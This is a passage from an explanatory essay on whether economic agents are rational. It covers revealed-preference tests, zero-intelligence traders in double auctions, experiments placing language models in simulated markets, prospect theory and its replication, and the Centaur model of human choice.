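*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports a much more powerful test, with 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant chose a position on a line, which determined how many points went into a blue account and how many into a red one. One sample line offered 20 blue points and 41 red, 55.4 blue and 17.6 red, or any other combination along the line. The computer then chose one account, with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, it picked one round at random and paid the participant a euro for every four points. The slope of the line, which changed from round to round, acted as the price of one kind of point in terms of the other.

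The efficiency index averaged 0.881 for the participants, against 0.659 for 25,000 simulated participants who chose at random. Choi and colleagues report that 22.8 percent of the real participants had no violations, while every simulated one had some. The power was therefore 1, and the predictive success of exact GARP was 0.228. That is about twice the highest possible score on the bread-and-milk test, even though most people failed. Varian had suggested treating anyone with an index above 0.95 as close enough to a maximizer, and 45.2 percent of participants met that standard. But there is no natural cutoff, so whether most people are "nearly" rational depends on how much waste an economist will ignore.

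Scores also varied between groups. Participants with low incomes wasted 3.3 percentage points more of their budgets than those with high incomes, and old participants wasted 5.1 points more than young ones. Choi and colleagues also compared each household's wealth with the score of whoever was most involved in its finances. Among households with similar incomes, education and family circumstances, a score one standard deviation higher went with 15 to 19 percent more wealth. The association changed little when they added further controls, such as income in earlier years. This suggests that the index measures something that matters outside the experiment, though it doesn't prove that consistency makes people richer.

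A person can pass GARP and still choose badly. Someone who always puts everything in the blue account passes perfectly, as if only blue points had any value. But both accounts are equally likely to count, so when a line offers 60 blue points or 100 red, taking the blue is a mistake. To detect such mistakes, the researchers added a mirror image of each choice with the colors swapped, which should make no difference to someone who cares only about the money. With these included, the average index fell to 0.733.

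Passing also doesn't show that a participant is calculating. A participant who always spends half of the budget on each account satisfies GARP, and the utility function log x₁ + log x₂ fits her choices exactly, but she may split the budget equally because that rule is easy to remember. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people can look consistent because they use simple rules to cope with a hard problem, and that the preferences revealed by their choices may then not be their real ones.

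### Tests with many goods

It seems natural that choosing consistently would be harder with more goods to compare. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, proved that the test actually becomes easier to pass. They studied the share A of all possible ways of spending the budgets that satisfy GARP. For a fixed number of shopping occasions and K goods, they showed that

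A ≥ 1 − C × exp(−cK)

The constants C and c are positive and do not depend on K, so the share of behavior that GARP excludes shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows. The proof assumes that relative prices stay within fixed limits and keep varying from good to good.

A shopper can violate GARP only by leaning toward goods that were relatively cheap on some other occasion, as the bread-and-milk shopper did. Random spending often leans that way when there are two goods, but with many goods it usually spreads thinly over all of them and the leanings cancel out, just as a long run of coin tosses comes out close to half heads.

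The effect is large even with a modest number of goods. Crawford and Tian ran simulations with price variation like that in the grocery records of 2,100 Denver-area households from 1993 to 1995. With ten shopping occasions, more than 90 percent of random behavior passed once there were nine goods, and 99.96 percent passed with 24. Raising the number of occasions to 50 helped, but 95 percent still passed with 20 goods. Even if budgets were chosen as in the Dutch experiment, where every random participant fails with two goods, 60 percent would pass with 20.

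An economist can recover some of the test's power by assuming more, for example that a shopper's ranking of breads does not depend on how much soap the shopper has. If she divides 24 goods into six separate groups of four in this way, the share of random behavior that passes the test falls to at most 7 percent. But a household that fails this stricter test may still be maximizing a utility function that doesn't divide into those groups.

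Supermarket records that satisfy GARP are therefore little evidence that a household maximizes anything. How weak the evidence looks does depend on treating every division of the budget as equally likely. Real shoppers who ignored prices would probably buy a few favorites out of habit rather than spread their money evenly over 24 goods, and they could violate GARP more or less often than random spenders do.

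### Whether choices are enough

In 2008 the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended an economics based only on choices. They argued that economic models make predictions only about choices, so brain scans cannot refute the models. On their view, saying that someone maximizes utility means only that the person's choices are consistent. Their argument resembles Friedman's dismissal of surveys of businessmen. It also explains why they would not mind that a participant in the Dutch experiment was following a simple rule.

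Hausman objects that choices reveal preferences only if we know what the person believes. Romeo drinks poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. A life with her is still available to him, so an observer who knew only his options and his choice would wrongly conclude that he prefers death to that life.

Beliefs can also depend on the options themselves. In a 1957 example from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant chooses salmon over steak. When he learns that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs, he switches to steak. He doesn't want snails, but he takes them as a sign that the cook can be trusted with a steak. Dasgupta and colleagues construct a game with a similar effect, in which a rational player chooses strategy a from a, b and c, but chooses c if b is withdrawn. Without b, the opponent has reason to play differently, so a no longer leads to the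 same result.

A defender of choice-only economics can answer that choices reveal beliefs too, since Savage's theory infers beliefs from bets. This works if the observer can offer the right bets, or can fix the beliefs in advance, as Choi and colleagues did by telling participants that the two accounts were equally likely. But a forecaster often has only a record of what someone did in ordinary circumstances. Two people might leave their umbrellas at home every day, one because she expects sunshine and the other because he hates carrying things. Their records are identical, but only she will take an umbrella when the radio announces heavy rain.

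## The view that market rules can stand in for rational traders

Some economists argue that limited budgets and the rules of trading produce much of the order that textbook writers attribute to rational choice. Their best-known evidence comes from experiments in which computer programs that named prices at random achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade. A forecaster who wants to predict the price of umbrellas may therefore not need to know what any particular buyer believes about the weather.

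### Becker's random shoppers

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that demand can fall as the price rises even if no shopper maximizes anything. Suppose each shopper has 100 dollars to divide between rice and other goods, and picks a point on her budget line at random. If rice costs 1 dollar a pound, she can buy anything from 0 to 100 pounds, so a large crowd of such shoppers buys 50 pounds each on average. If the price rises to 2 dollars, nobody can afford more than 50 pounds, and the average falls to 25. Peck (2006) gives the general formula:

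average demand = α × income / price

α is the average share of the budget that shoppers spend on rice, which is ½ in Becker's case. The same formula describes a single utility-maximizing shopper who always spends half of her budget on rice, so an economist who saw only the averages could not tell the two cases apart.

The result holds for crowds but not for every shopper, since about one random shopper in four buys more rice after the price doubles. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, quotes Becker's conclusion that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". The reverse is also possible, since a crowd of maximizers need not behave like a single maximizer. Peck (2004) explains that Becker also considered shoppers who try to keep buying whatever they bought before. Their total demand falls too, because anyone who used to buy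 more than 50 pounds can no longer afford to.

According to *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, economists have used Becker's random shoppers both to test the rational-agent model and to defend it as an as-if model. If even random shoppers buy less when prices rise, the complaint that people are irrational doesn't undermine the model's prediction about demand, but the fall in demand is also no evidence that people maximize.

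Becker took prices as given. According to Econlib, Mises's student Israel Kirzner replied the same year that not everyone in a market can take prices as given, and that at least some people must act purposefully for the market to reach equilibrium. When rice runs short, for example, someone has to raise the price, and a shopper who buys at random has no reason to.

### Smith's double auctions

Experimenters were already studying how traders arrive at a price. In 1948 Edward Chamberlin let buyers and sellers meet at random and bargain in private. Prices were volatile, and the traders realized only a fraction of the possible gains. In 1962 Vernon Smith instead used a double auction, in which buyers publicly post bids, sellers publicly post asks, and a trade occurs when the two cross.

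One of Smith's markets had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, and each could trade one unit per round. Smith privately gave each buyer a value, the most she could profitably pay, and each seller a cost, the least he could profitably accept. Both ranged from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. At a price of $2, six buyers are willing to buy and six sellers are willing to sell, so economists call $2 the competitive equilibrium price. No trader knew this figure. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) reprints Smith's results. The average price was $1.80 in the first round and $2.03 in the fifth, and the typical gap between a trade's price and $2 shrank from 11.8 to 3.5 percent of the equilibrium price.

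Smith's traders were people trying to make a profit, so it was natural to credit their efforts for the result.

### Traders with zero intelligence

Shyam Sunder came to doubt by accident that efficient markets need rational traders. After the 1987 stock market crash, which many people blamed on program trading, he taught a course at Carnegie Mellon in which students wrote programs to trade in a double auction. By his account in Sunder (2023), *The importance of structural rationality*, the students asked him to enter a program too, so he and Dan Gode wrote one with a single line of code. It asked a random price between its cost and 200 dollars when selling, and bid a random price between zero and its value when buying. It had no memory and did not try to make a profit. A market of 12 copies realized around 99 percent of the possible gains from trade, and they spent months looking for a bug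 that would explain the result.

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, reported a fuller comparison. They ran five markets with different supply and demand, each with 12 traders, and filled them in turn with business students and with two kinds of random program. The constrained programs could not offer to trade at a loss, while the unconstrained ones named any price from 1 to 200. The measure was allocative efficiency, the gains from trade that a market achieves as a share of the largest gains possible. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, summarizes the results:

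| Traders | Allocative efficiency | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Business students | Close to 99 percent | Quickly reached equilibrium |
| Constrained programs | Close to 99 percent | Volatile, but moved toward equilibrium within each period |
| Unconstrained programs | 90 percent or less | Did not converge |

Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure and not from its traders' motivation, intelligence or learning.

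### How the rules produce efficiency

A market with four traders shows how this can happen. Two buyers value a good at 10 and 6, and two sellers have costs of 2 and 8. The best outcome is for the first buyer to trade with the first seller, which gains 10 − 2 = 8, and for the other two to go home. If everyone trades, the total gain is only 6, whoever trades with whom:

10 + 6 − 2 − 8 = 6

Unconstrained programs keep trading until nobody is left, so they would achieve 6/8, or 75 percent. A high score can therefore come from an easy market. In *Double Auction Dynamics*, Gode and Sunder (2003) describe one market in which trading every unit would achieve 88 percent and another in which it would achieve 56 percent.

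Now suppose that traders cannot trade at a loss. If the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 2 first, the remaining buyer will pay at most 6 and the remaining seller needs at least 8, so the ban on losses prevents a second trade that would have reduced the total gain from 8 to 6. But if the buyer at 6 trades with the seller at 2 first, the buyer at 10 can still trade profitably with the seller at 8. The total gain is then 6, even though nobody has lost money.

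The auction makes the better order more likely, because a buyer who values the good more can bid higher, and the highest bid trades with the lowest ask if they cross. Suppose all four traders name fresh random prices in each round, with 12 as the sellers' upper limit. The first trade is then between the best buyer and the best seller 79 percent of the time, and expected efficiency is 95 percent. If a random buyer met a random seller in each round instead, the figures would be 64 percent and 91 percent. In this small market, then, the ban on losses raises expected efficiency from 75 to 91 percent, and the auction's priority rule raises it to 95 percent.

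Poor matching can lose a larger share of the possible gains in a larger market. In an example from Tubaro, buyers value five units at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. If the unit worth 10 trades with the one that costs 9, the unit worth 8 with the one that costs 7, and so on, every trade gains 1 and the total is 5, or 33 percent of the possible 15. A double auction makes such a sequence unlikely. Sunder also describes a simple model in which one buyer and one seller ought to trade and an unlimited number of other traders ought to stay out. Even there, random trading in a double auction achieves at least about 80 percent of the possible gains on average.

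### What random traders predict well

Random programs can predict things that the standard model gets wrong. In laboratory auctions with human traders, a price ceiling slightly above the equilibrium lowers prices at first. The standard model implies that it will make no difference, since nobody needed to charge more than the ceiling. When Gode and Sunder ran random programs in a market with an equilibrium price of 46.5, a ceiling of 47 lowered the average price from 46.5 to about 45. Random prices would normally fall on both sides of the equilibrium, and the ceiling cuts off most of those above it.

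The programs reproduced five of the seven effects that experimenters had found with people. One they could not reproduce was a brief jump in prices above the old ceiling after the ceiling was removed, which Gode and Sunder attribute to traders' memories. Because the programs never learn, they also react to a ceiling in every period, whereas human traders stop being affected by it once they have settled on the equilibrium price.

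A model of random trading has also explained data from a real exchange. Ladley describes a 2005 study by Farmer and co-authors, who modeled the London Stock Exchange as if traders placed orders at random. Their model accounted for 96 percent of the variation in the spread, the gap between the best bid and the best ask, and for 76 percent of the variation in a measure of how much prices move. But they used the exchange's records to estimate the rates at which orders arrive and are canceled. The model shows how orders arriving and being canceled at those rates produce spreads and price movements, but it doesn't explain why traders place or cancel those orders. A forecaster who expects traders to change their behavior would have to predict the new rates some other way.

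### Efficient trades at the wrong prices

A market can be efficient even when its prices are far from equilibrium. Suppose ten sellers each have one unit that costs them 50, and five buyers each want one unit and value it at 100. The equilibrium price is 50, because a seller without a customer would undercut any higher price. Random programs trading in this market will achieve every possible gain once five units are sold, whoever sells them. But no program will sell for less than 50, and many will sell for well above it, so the average price must be above equilibrium. Smith reported in 1965 that human traders reach the equilibrium price in such lopsided markets.

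*Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that when supply and demand are not roughly mirror images, the average price among random programs can differ substantially from the equilibrium price, by an amount that can be calculated in advance. Cliff and Bruten concluded that the convergence in Gode and Sunder's experiments was an artifact of the markets chosen. They then designed programs that adjust their profit margins after seeing other traders' offers, and these came much closer to human prices. Similarly, *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box* (Gode, Spear and Sunder, 2004) tested random programs that exchanged two goods. The programs used up nearly all the mutually beneficial trades but did not end with the holdings that competitive theory predicts.

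In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat argue that random programs' prices don't converge at all. Within a period, the range of possible prices narrows because the keenest traders tend to trade first and leave. At the start of the next period, everyone returns and prices scatter again. In their simulations, the median standard deviation of prices within a period was 8.53, compared with 1.70 in experiments with people. For programs that formed simple beliefs from past offers and trades, the figure was 1.74. Gjerstad and Shachat ask whether anyone would say the price of wheat had settled if it swung by hundreds of dollars a contract all morning, happened to finish near equilibrium, and did the same the next day.

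The evidence therefore supports the market-rules view much better for efficiency than for prices. Economists may be able to ignore how traders think when predicting whether goods will reach the people who value them most, but to predict prices they usually have to assume that traders learn.

### Whose rule is the ban on losses?

Gode and Sunder called the ban on losses "market discipline" and treated it as part of the institution. Gjerstad and Shachat object that no real market could enforce it. An exchange can check whether a buyer has enough money to pay, but not how much she values the good. Suppose a buyer values a good at 6 and has 50 to spend. To stop her from bidding 7, the exchange would have to find out her value and confiscate the other 44. In practice the buyer has to refuse losing trades herself, which takes some rationality.

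This criticism is right, and Sunder's later account largely accepts it. He writes that he and Gode assume traders have "the judgment to avoid losses", and that the freedom to refuse an offer does not help a buyer who doesn't know what the good is worth to her. The experiment is still surprising, because avoiding a loss is much easier than maximizing a profit. But it shows that traders need only a little rationality when the rules are good, not that they need none.

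### A hidden second chance

The programs also depended on a rule that Gode and Sunder had described as a simplification. After every trade, their market canceled all outstanding bids and asks, and the remaining programs had to name new random prices. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari tested this rule, called resampling, in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* (2011), using simulated markets with 200 constrained programs. Average efficiency was 91.0 percent with the rule and 49.7 percent without it. Almost all of the difference came from profitable trades that never happened. Without resampling, each program named one price for the whole session, so a buyer that bid far too low could not raise its bid.

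Resampling forces random programs to bid again, which people can do on their own when they bid too low. In *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* (LiCalzi and Pellizzari, 2008), learning greatly increased efficiency when the market did not resample and slightly reduced it when the market did. How much intelligence traders need depends on how often the rules let or make them correct a mistake.

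This doesn't refute the claim that a good market can make up for poor traders. LiCalzi and colleagues found that efficiency stayed above 90 percent even when the market canceled offers after only 70 percent of trades, chosen at random. Their results make the details of the rules look even more important, because a detail that other researchers had overlooked changed efficiency by 41 percentage points.

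### Language models in Smith's market

In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a survey of market design, Aldridge (2026) reads Gode and Sunder as showing that a market's structure mostly determines how well it works. She argues that rules will matter even more when the traders are software whose aims are hard to see. If a double auction works with programs that trade at random, one might expect it to work at least as well with language models, which can read the rules and reason about them.

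In September 2026 Struski and colleagues reported an experiment that put language models in Smith's market, with the same 11 buyers, 11 sellers and range of values and costs. They instructed each agent to maximize its profit and showed it the history of offers. In each of five rounds, the program running the market picked agents at random, up to 300 times, and invited each one to make an offer. Struski and colleagues ran the experiment ten times with each model. In the table, price dispersion is the typical distance of trades from the equilibrium price, as a percentage of that price.

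| Traders | Efficiency, round 1 | Efficiency, round 5 | Dispersion, round 1 | Dispersion, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79% | 91% | 27.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 67% | 20.1 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 72% | 24.7 | 28.1 |
| Smith's human traders | Not reported | Not reported | 11.8 | 3.5 |

Only the smallest model showed the steady improvement that Smith saw in people, and after five rounds its prices were about as scattered as people's were in the first round. Struski and colleagues warn that they did not design the experiment to test the effect of model size. The human figures also come from a single session, while the model figures are averages.

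The main problem was haggling. Agents usually improved an offer by one cent, the smallest step available. At that rate, closing a one-dollar gap between the best bid and the best ask takes 100 improvements, and a round allowed only 300 turns. GPT-5.4 agents almost never accepted an offer until the gap had nearly vanished, so they averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades per round when six would have been efficient. Gemini agents accepted offers when the gap was about 50 cents. Each one-cent step was a sensible way for an agent to protect its own profit, but together the steps used up the time in which everyone could have traded.

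Struski and colleagues concede that longer rounds might have produced more trades, but they argue that slow convergence is itself a drawback. Smith's market is also demanding. Its buyers' values span the same range as its sellers' costs, so if all 22 traded, the gains would add up to zero. GPT-5.4-mini's 91 percent is therefore more impressive than the same score would be in an easy market.

These results do not show that language models trade worse than random programs. The agents were told never to make losing trades, but the market's rules allowed them to, whereas Gode and Sunder's constrained programs could not make such trades. The markets also differed in supply and demand and in how they handled offers. A direct comparison would require running constrained random programs under Struski and colleagues' rules. But the haggling shows that random behavior is not the worst case. Random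 programs often make generous offers by accident, which helps trades go through, while agents that all tend to hold out for better prices can fail to reach deals.

### Five ways to run the same market

If rules matter this much, changing them should change the results even when the traders stay the same. LiCalzi and Pellizzari found this in *The Allocative Effectiveness of Market Protocols Under Intelligent Trading*, using simple programs that could trade repeatedly until goods reached the right owners. With one central auction per session, or a dealer who quotes prices, the programs made at most 4 percent more trades than necessary. In a double auction, they made at least 40 percent more. Giving the programs some intelligence about prices reduced the unnecessary trades but did not remove the difference between the markets.

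Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, tried the same thing with language models in August 2026. Four buyers had values of 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The largest possible gain was 120, from three trades. He kept the values, costs and number of agents fixed and compared five institutions:

- In a call market, everyone submits a sealed offer, and a central rule matches the highest bids with the lowest asks.
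- In a double auction, agents arrive one at a time and accept a standing offer, post their own or pass.
- In a posted-offer market, sellers set prices and buyers choose among them.
- In a posted-bid market, buyers set prices and sellers choose.
- In bilateral bargaining, random pairs each make one proposal and trade if the two overlap.

The table gives efficiency in percent, averaged over ten markets of five periods for each combination.

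| Institution | All models | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Double auction | 71.5 | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
| Posted offers | 66.5 | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 |
| Posted bids | 66.2 | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4 | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

The call market did best on average, probably because the central rule does the matching and an agent only has to state a reasonable price. The rules also changed who benefited, with most of the gains going to the side that did not set the prices. Buyers received 83.7 percent of the gains when sellers set the prices and 14.3 percent when buyers set them.

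Most of these scores are poor. If all eight agents had traded, the gain would have been 310 − 225 = 85, or 71 percent of the maximum. The models' average in the double auction was no higher, and their averages in three of the other institutions were lower. Chupilkin's double auction gave each agent only one turn per period, so an agent that misjudged its offer had to wait until the next period to correct it, much like a random program without resampling.

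The differences between models were as large as those between institutions. Switching from bilateral bargaining to a call market raised average efficiency by 32 points, but within the double auction, the best model beat the worst by 54 points. Gemini was perfect in one institution and the weakest of the four models in another. Its results in a call market would have been a very poor guide to its performance in a double auction, and a test of one agent's preferences would not have predicted that performance either. To predict how a market of language models will perform, a forecaster needs results from those models under the rules they will face.

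## The behavioral case that departures from the model are systematic

Becker's shoppers and Gode and Sunder's programs chose at random, so their mistakes had no pattern. Behavioral economists, who bring findings from psychology into economics, argue that most people depart from the rational-agent model in the same ways. If they are right, the model will be wrong even about averages, and a forecaster who knows the departures can improve on its predictions.

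### The Allais choices

Allais asked people to choose twice between gambles for very large sums. In dollars, the first choice is between A and B, and the second is between C and D:

- A: 1 million for certain.
- B: a 10 percent chance of 5 million, an 89 percent chance of 1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing.
- C: an 11 percent chance of 1 million, otherwise nothing.
- D: a 10 percent chance of 5 million, otherwise nothing.

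Many people choose A and then D. Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of nothing, 1 million and 5 million. An expected-utility maximizer prefers A to B only if

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0)

Subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)

The same agent prefers D to C only if

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0)

Subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

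0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1)

The second result contradicts the first, so no utility function over money fits both answers, however cautious the chooser is. A raffle with 100 tickets shows what has gone wrong:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | Nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | Nothing |
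| D | Nothing | 5 million | Nothing |

A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. By the independence axiom, those tickets should not affect either choice, and on the first 11 tickets the two choices are identical. Savage himself chose A and D when Allais asked him, then drew up a table like this one and decided he had made a mistake.

A defender of expected utility can say that winning nothing is worse after turning down a sure million than it is otherwise. If we count the two cases as different outcomes, the contradiction disappears. But the defender then has to say how much worse it is, and whether the same disappointment affects other gambles.

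### Prospect theory

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory, which they revised in 1992. It keeps the idea of a weighted average but changes what people average and how they weight it. For a gamble that pays x with probability p and a smaller gain y otherwise, the value is

V = w(p) × v(x) + [1 − w(p)] × v(y)

The function v replaces utility. It measures gains and losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now, instead of total wealth:

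v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

When α and β are below 1, each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. The multiplier λ represents loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to hurt more than an equal gain pleases. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated λ at about 2.25. Suppose someone with 10,000 dollars can toss a coin to win 150 or lose 100. If each side of the coin gets equal weight and α and β are 1, the toss is worth 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100 = −37.5, so she refuses. An expected-utility maximizer whose utility is the square root of her wealth would accept. Loss aversion also predicts the endowment effect, in which people ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it.

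The function w replaces each probability with a decision weight. One common form is

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, fitted this form to the answers of students in Zurich and estimated γ at 0.525 and δ at 0.5. With those numbers, a 5 percent chance gets a weight of 9.6 percent and a 95 percent chance gets 70 percent. Their estimates of α and β were close to 1, so we can treat v as proportional to money within gains and within losses. The theory then predicts four attitudes to risk:

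| Gamble | Average result | Worth to the chooser | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent chance of winning 100 francs | +5 | +9.6 | Buys lottery tickets |
| 95 percent chance of winning 100 | +95 | +70 | Settles for a smaller sure gain |
| 5 percent chance of losing 100 | −5 | −9.6 | Buys insurance |
| 95 percent chance of losing 100 | −95 | −70 | Gambles to avoid a sure loss |

Probability weighting also explains the Allais choices. In the 1992 version, the weights depend on the chance of doing at least as well as each outcome, and a person chooses A and D if

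1 − w(0.99) > w(0.10) × [v(5) − v(1)] / v(1) > w(0.11) − w(0.10)

Under expected utility the left and right sides are both 0.01, so no value can lie between them. With the Zurich weights they are 0.152 and 0.007, because the step from 99 percent to certainty counts for far more than the step from 10 to 11 percent. The theory then predicts that anyone who values 5 million at between 1.05 and 2.1 times as much as 1 million will choose A and D.

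Changing the reference point also produces departures from the model. In 1986 Tversky and Kahneman asked some people to imagine being 300 dollars richer and to choose between a sure gain of 100 and an even chance of gaining 200 or nothing. Others were to imagine being 500 dollars richer and to choose between a sure loss of 100 and an even chance of losing 200 or nothing. Both groups faced the same final results, either 400 dollars for certain or an even chance of 300 or 500. But 72 percent of the first group took the sure option, compared with 36 percent of the second.

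### Whether the findings replicate

For their 1979 paper, Kahneman and Tversky asked small groups of students and staff hypothetical questions. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put 17 of the paper's 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies and amounts. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) reports that 16 of the 17 pooled results matched the originals, as did 12 of the 13 contrasts between questions on which prospect theory rested. When they analyzed each country separately, 81 percent of the effects replicated, but 77 percent were smaller than in 1979.

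The direction of these effects is therefore well established, but their size is less certain. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, a 2025 replication, repeated the questions about being 300 or 500 dollars richer and found that 84 percent of people avoided risk when choosing between gains, compared with 56 percent when choosing between losses. The wording still mattered, but most people no longer gambled to avoid the loss. *How does decision-making change during challenging times?* reports that the switch to gambling over losses largely vanished in Italian samples surveyed during periods of great uncertainty. Forecasts based on the original percentages would have been badly wrong in both cases.

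### How much of behavior each model captures

Showing that people violate a model doesn't tell a forecaster how much accuracy she loses by using it. Fudenberg and colleagues measure this with what they call completeness:

completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − smallest achievable error)

Their data came from 179 students who each stated the sure amount they considered as good as each of 50 lotteries, half over gains and half over losses. The naive rule predicts that people value a lottery at its average payoff. To estimate the smallest achievable error, the researchers predicted each answer from the average of other answers about the same lottery. No rule that uses only the prizes and probabilities can do much better than that. Errors are squared differences, averaged over answers the models had not seen:

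| Prediction rule | Error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Average answer for each lottery | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory removed 36.43 of the 38.23 points of error that any such rule could remove, or about 95 percent. Its predictions still typically missed by about 8 francs, because the students disagreed with one another. Expected utility did badly because a single utility curve cannot represent people overvaluing small chances and undervaluing large ones. The best-fitting curve was almost a straight line, with money raised to the power 0.98. *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the study, puts the share of removable error that prospect theory removed at 92 percent.

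Prospect theory has more adjustable parameters than expected utility, so it might have succeeded by being able to fit anything. This is the vacuity charge turned against a rival of utility maximization. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, tested it by fitting models to invented valuations that were sensible but otherwise arbitrary. A restrictiveness near 0 means that a model can fit almost any such pattern, and 1 means that it does no better than the average-payoff rule. They measured completeness on the 25 lotteries over gains:

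| Model | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 25% | 0.85 |
| Disappointment aversion | 27% | 0.25 |
| Probability weighting alone (γ) | 69% | 0.74 |
| Prospect theory without δ | 98% | 0.58 |
| Full prospect theory | 98% | 0.12 |
| TabPFN, a general-purpose AI model for tables of data | 100% | 0.01 |

Full prospect theory is very flexible, but fixing δ at 1 makes it rule out far more without reducing its accuracy, so its success does not come from flexibility alone. Disappointment aversion, which is formally related to the defense that Allais's critics offered, is much more flexible than expected utility but predicts hardly any better.

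Fitted models also have an advantage that a forecaster lacks, because researchers choose their parameters using answers from the same experiment. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, instead drew parameters from ranges based on earlier studies, and prospect theory kept 66 percent of its fitted completeness. This lower score is probably a better guide to how well the theory would do with a new group of people.

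Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices between pairs of gambles in 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They used neural networks to find the best possible version of each theory, and checked how often it predicted which gamble most people would choose in new problems:

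| Theory | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with the best utility function | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory with the best value and weighting functions | 82.33% |
| A mixture of the two | 84.15% |
| Neural network free to use any rule | 84.81% |

Expected utility looks much better here than in the Zurich data, partly because a model can badly misjudge how much people value each gamble and still predict which one they prefer. These percentages also include correct predictions on problems where one gamble is obviously better, whereas completeness excludes whatever the naive rule already gets right. A forecaster who needs only the majority's choice loses little by using expected utility if she can learn the utility function from thousands of similar choices, but one who has to price an insurance policy may lose a great deal.

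The unrestricted network did best because it let the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer. Peterson and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy from their mixture, which switches between two value functions and two weighting functions depending on the problem. Only one of its value functions shows loss aversion, so loss aversion may matter only in some kinds of choice.

### Centaur

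Marcel Binz and colleagues went further and dropped theories of choice altogether. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), they introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. They built it by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on written transcripts of 160 experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. Centaur reads a description of the task and the participant's choices so far, then predicts the next one.

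According to a critical commentary, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Centaur predicted choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. It also predicted the choices of participants it had not seen and choices in some new tasks. But when Binz and colleagues reused a study of four economic games in which participants had to predict the moves of either people or an artificial player, Centaur was right 64 percent of the time about people and 35 percent about the artificial player. The original participants had also predicted people more accurately. Centaur's accuracy seems to depend on the agent resembling the people in its training data.

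*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behavior but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people decide, and that the same method could model data from any source. The second point is true of the method, which could have trained Centaur to fit almost any pattern of choices, but the trained model makes definite predictions that can fail, as they did for the artificial player. Similarly, Einsiedler found that prospect theory's formula rules out little until someone supplies typical parameter values.

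The lack of a mechanism is a bigger problem for a forecaster. If Centaur predicts that people will reject a new pension plan, she can't tell whether they would dislike the risk or misunderstand the offer, so she doesn't know whether a clearer leaflet would change the result. She also can't tell from Centaur's record alone whether the new plan is too different from the training experiments for the prediction to be reliable.

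Even so, Binz and colleagues showed that Centaur can help researchers find a mechanism. In one experiment, people chose between products rated by experts of differing reliability. Another language model had generated the explanation that people switch between two rules: count the positive ratings, or follow the most reliable expert. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this explanation did not. Those choices suggested that people blend the two rules, and a simple model based on the blend predicted as well as Centaur.

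### Whether errors cancel out

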